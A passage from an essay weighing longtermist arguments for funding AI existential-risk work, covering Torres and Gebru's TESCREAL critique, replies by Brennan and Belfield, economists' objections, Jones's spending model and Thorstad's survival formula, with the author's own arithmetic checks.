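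She also pointed out that longtermists have written papers treating fanaticism as a serious problem, and that Häggström supports longtermism and resents how Torres used his example. The rejoinder ends before reaching either point, with a promise to address the second half of her post the following week. Her reply on fanaticism shows that longtermists noticed the danger, but not that they have a solution, and all the solutions philosophers have proposed are uncomfortable to accept.

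Haydn Belfield, who worked at the Cambridge centre Torres had visited, conceded more. In *Response to Torres' The Case Against Longtermism*, he answered an earlier short book in which Torres denied that cutting a risk from 0.001 to 0.0001 per cent could be morally equivalent to saving thousands of people. Belfield agreed that the early Bostrom had put his case in a "very counterintuitive way" and explicitly connected the worry to Pascal's mugging, but he thought newer versions of longtermism avoid it. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates the total existential risk this century at 1 in 6, and Belfield wrote that the right policies, such as strong arms control, could reduce existential risk by 1 to 10 per cent.

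If Belfield means 1 to 10 per cent of Ord's figure, and the catastrophe would kill everyone, that saves between 13 million and 133 million living people in expectation, which nobody would call a Pascal's mugging. But Belfield gives no source for the 1 to 10 per cent, and the figure is for what governments might achieve together, not what a donor can buy. Ord's estimate of 1 in 6, or about 17 per cent, doesn't count against Torres either, because it falls within Torres's own range. The two estimates measure slightly different things, because Ord includes disasters that leave survivors with no good future, but Ord and Torres hardly disagree about how much danger humanity is in.

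### What the TESCREAL paper adds

Torres's next major target was the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru published "The TESCREAL Bundle" in the journal First Monday in April 2024. The acronym stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The first four are, roughly, hopes for redesigned humans, limitless growth, superhuman machines and a universe remade by our descendants. Rationalism is the community that formed around the forum LessWrong.

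At an event recorded in Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres explained that people such as Bostrom belonged to so many of these groups that listing them every time had become unmanageable. Gebru said she was mainly interested in the link to eugenics, which is the paper's central claim. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, summarises the paper as arguing that the framework behind much of the pursuit of AGI has its roots in twentieth-century eugenics, and that companies use talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to avoid accountability.

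According to Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, which goes through the paper section by section, Gebru and Torres trace effective altruists' shift in focus from global poverty to the far future back to expected-value calculations. These use the arithmetic that Matthews attacked, here with Bostrom's figure of 10^58 possible digital people. But Gebru and Torres also report that leading figures in these movements put the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at 16 to 20 per cent or more, so the paper does not portray these people as acting on minute probabilities.

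Gebru and Torres also argue, in the abstract reprinted by the Center for Genetics and Society, that engineers can test a system built for a specific use but cannot properly test an undefined one like AGI for safety. Globaia gives the example of Galactica, a Meta model advertised as able to summarise papers, solve maths problems "and more". Meta withdrew the public demo after three days because users had got it to produce nonsense that sounded authoritative. If Gebru and Torres are right, a donor who funds research into "safe AGI" may be paying for safety that nobody can verify, however likely a catastrophe is.

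### Money for safety and the race

The paper's account of funding suggests an even more awkward possibility, that money meant to make AI safe helped to speed it up. Matthews had suspected something similar of safety research in 2015. Gebru and Torres name the donors and investors:

- DeepMind had early funding from Peter Thiel, Elon Musk and Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder who also paid for existential risk research. Its co-founder Demis Hassabis approached Thiel after the 2010 Singularity Summit, a conference run by Yudkowsky's institute.
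- OpenAI started in 2015 with pledges of $1 billion. Open Philanthropy, the effective altruist grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, gave it $30 million in 2017.
- Anthropic raised $704 million within about a year of its founding in 2021. Of this, $500 million came from the companies of Sam Bankman-Fried, then one of effective altruism's biggest donors.

These sums are evidence of different things. Open Philanthropy's grant was charity, but OpenAI would probably have managed without it, since it was only 3 per cent of what OpenAI's founders had pledged and 0.3 per cent of the $10 billion that Microsoft reportedly invested later. Bankman-Fried's $500 million was 71 per cent of Anthropic's early money, so it may well have made a difference, but it was an investment, not a donation. DeepMind's case may be the most telling, because the movement supplied an introduction, which doesn't appear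 in any list of grants.

Fear, as well as money, may have contributed to the pursuit of AGI. The TESCREAL paper presents utopia as the prize for building AGI, and the threat of apocalypse as the reason only the right people can be trusted to build it. Ahmed wrote in *Whose Safety?* (2026) that the danger has not stopped these groups from developing AGI but "animates their quest to develop it first".

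None of this requires doubting expected value. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a grant has a 2 in 100,000 chance of preventing extinction and a 3 in 100,000 chance of causing it. The expected loss is 80,000 lives if we count only people now alive, and 100 billion if we also count Bostrom's 10^16 future lives. The mugger can always rescue his offer by promising more, but a larger future makes a harmful grant worse. Someone who fully accepts Bostrom's reasoning therefore has the most reason to find out whether a grant to an AI company raises or lowers the risk of extinction. Gebru and Torres's history gives grounds for suspicion, but it can't show what would have happened without the money.

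### Brennan's reply

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan accepts that the label is useful for identifying shared premises that an outsider might miss. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research indefinitely, and the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that delay causes deaths, yet both assume that AI will largely decide the future and that minds descended from ours should spread across the stars. But Brennan thinks Torres treats everyone who holds one of the seven beliefs as holding them all, when plenty of effective altruists worry about AI without being transhumanists.

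Brennan also addresses Pascal's mugging, arguing that philosophers in these movements debate such arguments mostly as paradoxes they would like to escape, and that no significant number of people have reshaped their lives around a one-in-a-billion chance that AI will arrive. Brennan adds that Torres has found little evidence that anyone has acted on the worst thought experiments.

Brennan then admits, in Torres's favor, that most ethicists ignore their own conclusions once they leave the classroom, while rationalists and effective altruists sometimes act on theirs, and "there, of course, comes the danger". Members of these groups talk about "getting off the crazy train", which means refusing to follow an argument past some point. Brennan concedes that it's difficult to find a principled place to get off, and that people change the subject when someone asks how they chose theirs. It matters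 most that a person stops short of genocide, even if they give no reason, but Torres is entitled to ask what would happen if somebody didn't stop.

Farsight reports Torres's argument that people who see AGI as a threat to civilisation's existence will accept almost any sacrifice to prevent it. The argument doesn't depend on small probabilities, since it applies at least as well to someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 50 per cent as to someone who puts it at one in a trillion. Torres's example is Yudkowsky's support for a treaty that would permit military strikes on countries developing dangerous AI, even at some risk of nuclear war. Brennan replies that Torres also wants a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, and can't say how anyone would enforce it without threatening force. That's a fair reply, and it means Torres and Yudkowsky both need some limit on what a government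 may do to prevent a catastrophe.

Brennan thinks the real disagreement is over facts. People who expect AI to cause extinction within 30 years worry about AI, people who don't worry more about climate change, and "the philosophy doesn't really enter into it". That is probably true of many critics, but not of Torres, who thinks extinction is quite likely and wants AI research to stop. Torres's view of the size of the danger is closer to Yudkowsky's than to that of most of the public. Torres and Yudkowsky disagree over whether the unborn have a claim on us, and over whether anyone should be trying to build a safe AGI.

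### Does extinction talk crowd out present harms?

Critics of AI safety spending often say that talk of extinction distracts people from harm that AI is already doing. Gebru and Torres quote an exchange in which someone asked Max Tegmark, co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, about present harms such as biometric surveillance. He replied that once we're all extinct, the other issues "cease to even matter". AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) likewise argues that a concrete possibility of extinction makes every other problem seem small, and gives funders' decisions as an example, including the $336 million that Open Philanthropy has directed to AI safety research.

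This counts against the spending only if the money or attention would otherwise have gone to present harms and done more good there. A large safety budget doesn't show either. Globaia retells the paper's story of Lesan AI, a start-up that translates Ethiopian languages. Investors walked away because they thought OpenAI and Meta had made it obsolete, although the big companies' models perform poorly in those languages. This is a real case of crowding out, but the investors left because of their faith in general-purpose AI rather than fear of it.

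Ahmed challenges the ranking itself. If anti-Blackness is already a catastrophe for the people living under it, a field that reserves that word for extinction has decided in advance whose safety counts. Defenders can reply that extinction would kill those people too, but that justifies safety work only if the work makes extinction less likely, whereas a campaign against a biased system may help someone within the year.

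The distraction argument is stronger for donors who have already set aside a fixed sum to give away. Torres believed that effective altruists were moving from global poverty to longtermism, and feared that poor people would "get left behind once again". Brennan answers that large funders such as Open Philanthropy spread their money across both causes, taking the easier opportunities in each before the harder ones. That is true of a foundation with billions to spend, but someone with $5,000 to give usually has to choose. If the money goes to AI safety instead of malaria nets, about one person dies whom it would have saved, by the usual estimates.

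## Economists on spending against small chances of catastrophe

Economists routinely weigh small chances against large losses, and several well-known ones have criticised effective altruism or the fear of AI. Of these, only Tyler Cowen mentions Pascal, and he refers to Pascal's wager rather than Pascal's mugging. John Quiggin, Russ Roberts and Noah Smith make other criticisms, each of which needs a different answer.

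### Cowen and the thousand-year clock

In a December 2022 talk at the University of St Andrews, Cowen was friendly to effective altruism on the whole but thought it put too much weight on existential risk. He said that even if the risk of a major nuclear war is tiny in any one year, such a war is quite likely at some point in the next thousand years. A civilisation that probably won't last that long is very unlikely to be colonising the galaxy in 30,000 years. To Cowen, letting such a future guide decisions today looked more like Pascal's wager than the sensible use of a probability.

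If civilisation had a 1 in 500 risk of collapse each year, a figure invented for illustration, its chance of lasting 30,000 years would be about 1 in 10^26. The problem is that Bostrom's 10^52 future lives would outweigh even those odds. But the tiny probability here is that of the enormous future, so Cowen's argument would stand even if an AI catastrophe were quite likely.

His other objections are unrelated to Pascal's mugging. He worries more about nuclear war than AI, wants the United States to build powerful AI before China does, and suspects that people working on AI safety have so far made AI riskier by getting everyone to think about how it could go wrong.

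Cowen had put a more general objection to MacAskill that July, in the Conversations with Tyler episode *William MacAskill on Effective Altruism, Moral Progress, and Cultural Innovation* (2022). A demon offers a bet with a 51 per cent chance of doubling everything of value in the world and a 49 per cent chance of destroying it all. Cowen would refuse, though he said that Sam Bankman-Fried had accepted. MacAskill didn't want the bet either, but pointed out that these probabilities are nothing like the tiny ones in Pascalian cases. Cowen then raised the chance of doubling to 90 per cent and supposed that the bet was repeated 200 times. After 200 rounds, the world has about a 1 in 1.4 billion chance of still existing, while the expected value is about 10^51 times the starting value. As with the devil's swaps in Beckstead and Thomas's story, accepting a series of attractive bets leads to near-certain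 ruin.

Cowen concluded that utilitarian calculations work for middling questions, such as whether rent control is a good idea, but fail at the extremes. MacAskill asked where the middle ends, and whether that was at a thousand lives or a billion. He preferred to blame the way expected value trades probability against value, and admitted that he also stops following the argument before it reaches infinite rewards. Cowen's rule is hard to apply to AI because he doesn't say whether saving 8 billion living people, a far larger matter than rent control but far smaller than filling the galaxy, counts as middling or extreme.

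### Three different complaints

The Australian economist John Quiggin objects to counting people who may never exist. In *Against the Repugnant Conclusion* (2023), writing as John Q, he argues that utilitarianism is a political philosophy about sharing out a community's resources. He sees utility as a theoretical device for comparing ways of sharing, which nobody can measure in people's heads and add up. In *Utilitarianism* (2026), he notes that analysts who use a welfare function to judge a policy apply it to a fixed population. He complains in the same post that longtermism makes it our main goal to produce as many descendants as possible, so long as total utility rises.

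Many longtermists would reject that description, since one can want humanity to survive without wanting the largest possible population. In any case, Quiggin's objection would apply just as well if the descendants were certain to exist, so it is closer to Torres's view of the unborn than to a complaint about small probabilities.

Roberts, who hosts the podcast EconTalk, questions how far data can guide this kind of choice. 80,000 Hours' *Russ Roberts on whether it's more effective to help strangers* opens with someone who could either help a niece with her exams or try to join the State Department to make war between the United States and China less likely. Many effective altruists would happily recommend the State Department, and Roberts worries that this might be a mistake. Even someone who thinks war is likely could share his worry if they wonder what difference one more official would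 make.

Smith, who writes the newsletter Noahpinion, called the risk from AGI "deeply unknowable and inestimable" in *LLMs are not going to destroy the human race* (2023). In *My thoughts on AI safety* (2025), he compared the problem to ants five million years ago trying to guess what humans would one day do to their anthills. He was arguing against halting a technology out of fear, not against paying for safety research.

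By early 2026 Smith was more worried. In *Updated thoughts on AI risk*, he admits he failed to foresee AI that writes and runs its own code. He now fears that a terrorist could use such a system to design 100 lethal viruses and hack laboratories into making them. He still can't estimate the probability, but he changed his mind when he saw a plausible way for it to happen. As Carey argued against Matthews, an uncertain probability isn't necessarily tiny. The uncertainty does, however, make it hard for a donor to claim to know what a grant will achieve.

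### How much money is in dispute

Torres's 2021 figure of $46.1 billion covered every cause in effective altruism and was for money committed, not spent. The philosopher Alice Crary wrote in *The toxic ideology of longtermism* that the movement's groups were directing over $400 million a year. At that rate, $46.1 billion would last more than a century.

Recent yearly totals for AI safety grants alone are hard to find. The $336 million that AlgorithmWatch reported in 2025 came from one funder, Open Philanthropy, apparently over several years. That is about 0.7 per cent of the sum Torres cited.

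### Jones's calculation

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones argues for sums roughly a thousand times larger, and his main calculation gives no weight to future generations.

Jones starts with the value of a life, which US agencies that write safety rules put at about $10 million. Economists base that figure on what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of dying. At that value, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the roughly $85,000 that the US economy produces per person in a year. Spread over 20 years, that $100,000 comes to between 5 and 6 per cent of GDP annually, provided the money removes the whole risk. Jones compares this with Covid-19, which carried a mortality risk of about 0.3 per cent. Americans gave up nearly 4 per cent of GDP to limit it, though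 he concedes there is little reason to think this was the right amount.

His model then allows for spending that only partly works. AI has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone at the end of ten years, and no amount of money can remove half of that risk. Spending a year's GDP removes half of the rest, which lowers the total risk from 1 per cent to 0.75 per cent. A second year's GDP lowers it to 0.625 per cent. According to the model, society should keep spending until another dollar spent on safety is worth no more than the consumption it replaces. That point comes at 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for the decade, which leaves a risk of 0.67 per cent. Giving weight to one future generation as large as the present one raises the share to 29.5 per cent.

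Since nobody knows the right inputs, Jones ran the model 10 million times with different ones, drawing the risk from between 0 and 2 per cent. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP, but in 33 per cent of the runs it was nothing, mostly because the risk was small and money did little to reduce it. In the main example, the best amount falls to zero if the risk is 0.1 per cent instead of 1 per cent, if spending can remove only a tenth of the risk, or if spending a year's GDP removes only a tenth of the risk that can be removed.

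In the forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude), Impatient_Longtermist (2025) converts 1 to 8 per cent of US GDP into $290 billion to $1.5 trillion a year. The upper figure should be about $2.3 trillion.

### Years and decades

The 15.8 per cent figure also conflicts with Jones's own valuation, which is a bigger problem. By his figures, removing the removable half of the risk is worth about 60 per cent of one year's income. Spending 15.8 per cent of income for ten years would remove only two-thirds of that half, a benefit worth about 40 per cent of a year's income, but would cost 158 per cent, roughly four times as much.

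The March 2025 version of the model seems to measure the value of life in years of consumption and the cost of safety in ten-year periods, so the cost looks ten times smaller than it is. When both are measured in years, the best amount to spend against a 1 per cent risk is zero, and spending is worthwhile only when the risk is above about 2.4 per cent.

After the correction, Jones's assumptions support spending 15.8 per cent of GDP if the chance of extinction is 10 per cent, and 8.3 per cent if it is 5 per cent. Jones had originally given 8.3 per cent as the figure for a chance of half of 1 per cent. He cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question. Anyone who trusts those estimates can still defend a very large budget. But Jones chose 1 per cent to be cautious, and at 1 per cent his assumptions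 don't support spending anything.

### What governments should pay

Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, also leave future people out, for a political reason. They say the longtermist argument "overshoots" because it implies that humanity should reduce existential risk even if that requires extreme sacrifices from people alive now, and a democratic government can't adopt such a policy. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already implies that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes, and that longtermists should make this level of spending their political goal.

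Counting future lives can justify spending far too much on a small cut in the risk of extinction. A government that values 340 million living Americans at $10 million each should pay up to $3.4 billion for a one-in-a-million cut. If it counts Bostrom's 10^16 future lives at the same price, it should pay up to $100,000 trillion, hundreds of times what the world produces in a year. Jones looks for the ideal share of GDP to spend, whereas Shulman and Thornley want a test that voters could accept, but both cap the payoff at the value of people now alive, so a mugger could not change either result in his favour by promising more.

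### From governments to donors

Neither argument shows that a donor should choose AI safety over malaria nets. A government may reasonably pay millions of dollars to save one of its citizens, while a donor can save a life abroad for about $5,000. A project can easily be worth its cost to a government and still save fewer lives per dollar than malaria nets.

Jones assumes, in one example, that the risk is 10 per cent and that the United States could cut it by 2.5 percentage points by spending a year's GDP, about $29 trillion. That would save 8.5 million Americans in expectation, at about $3.4 million each, well below $10 million. If everyone on Earth counts, it would save 200 million people at $145,000 each, and malaria nets would still be 29 times cheaper. The hypothetical $1 billion programme described earlier came out at $125 a life only because it assumed that each dollar reduces the risk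 by more than a thousand times as much.

Jones didn't derive his figures for effectiveness from evidence about AI safety work, and he varied them widely because they are so uncertain. The figures also apply to spending on the scale of a national economy. The first few hundred million dollars might do far more good per dollar if they pay for the best research, or they might do almost none.

In all 10 million runs of Jones's model, spending either reduces the risk or has no effect, so none allows for Cowen's suspicion that safety work has raised it. One commenter on *Is voting a Pascal's mugging?* wrote that everyone they knew who disliked donating to AI safety thought the chance of improving the outcome was too low. Jones avoids the objection about astronomical payoffs, but he doesn't answer this one, because he assumes that spending has a high enough chance of helping.

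### If the danger never passes

The philosopher David Thorstad expresses Cowen's idea about survival as a formula in *High risk, low reward*. If every century of human life has the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r, the expected value of the future is v(1 − r)/r. That is four times the value of one century if the risk is 20 per cent per century, and 999 times if it is 0.1 per cent.

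Halving the risk for this century, while leaving later centuries as they were, gains half a century of human life whether the risk per century was 20 per cent or 2 per cent. At 20 per cent, halving the risk adds 10 percentage points to the chance of survival, and surviving is worth five centuries, this one and the four expected after it. At 2 per cent, halving adds only one point, but surviving is worth 50 centuries. Removing this century's risk entirely is worth only one century, however high the risk was.

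The result is worse for pessimists if two projects cut the risk by the same number of percentage points. A cut of 0.1 points is worth half as much as the present century when the risk is 0.2 per cent, but only a two-hundredth as much when it is 20 per cent. Thorstad also considers a case where value grows steadily from century to century. Cutting a 20 per cent risk by a tenth is then still worth only half as much as the present century, while the same proportional cut to a 0.2 per cent risk is worth as much as 50 such centuries.

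Pessimists can answer this objection by arguing that the danger is temporary. Thorstad calls this the "time of perils" hypothesis, after a phrase from the astronomer Carl Sagan. If the risk is 20 per cent this century and 0.1 per cent in every later one, halving it now is worth 100 centuries instead of half a century. If the risk stays at 20 per cent for ten centuries before it drops, halving it now is worth about 14 centuries. Thorstad thinks the hypothesis is poorly supported. Some people hope that a safe superintelligence would protect humanity from all later dangers, but a donor who relies on this has to believe both that the donation will help and that safety will last for many centuries.

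Thorstad's argument barely weakens Jones's, because a dangerous future doesn't make people alive today any less worth saving. In Jones's model, a higher risk strengthens the case for spending. Someone who accepts Thorstad's argument and rejects the time of perils hypothesis can still give to AI safety to protect people alive today.
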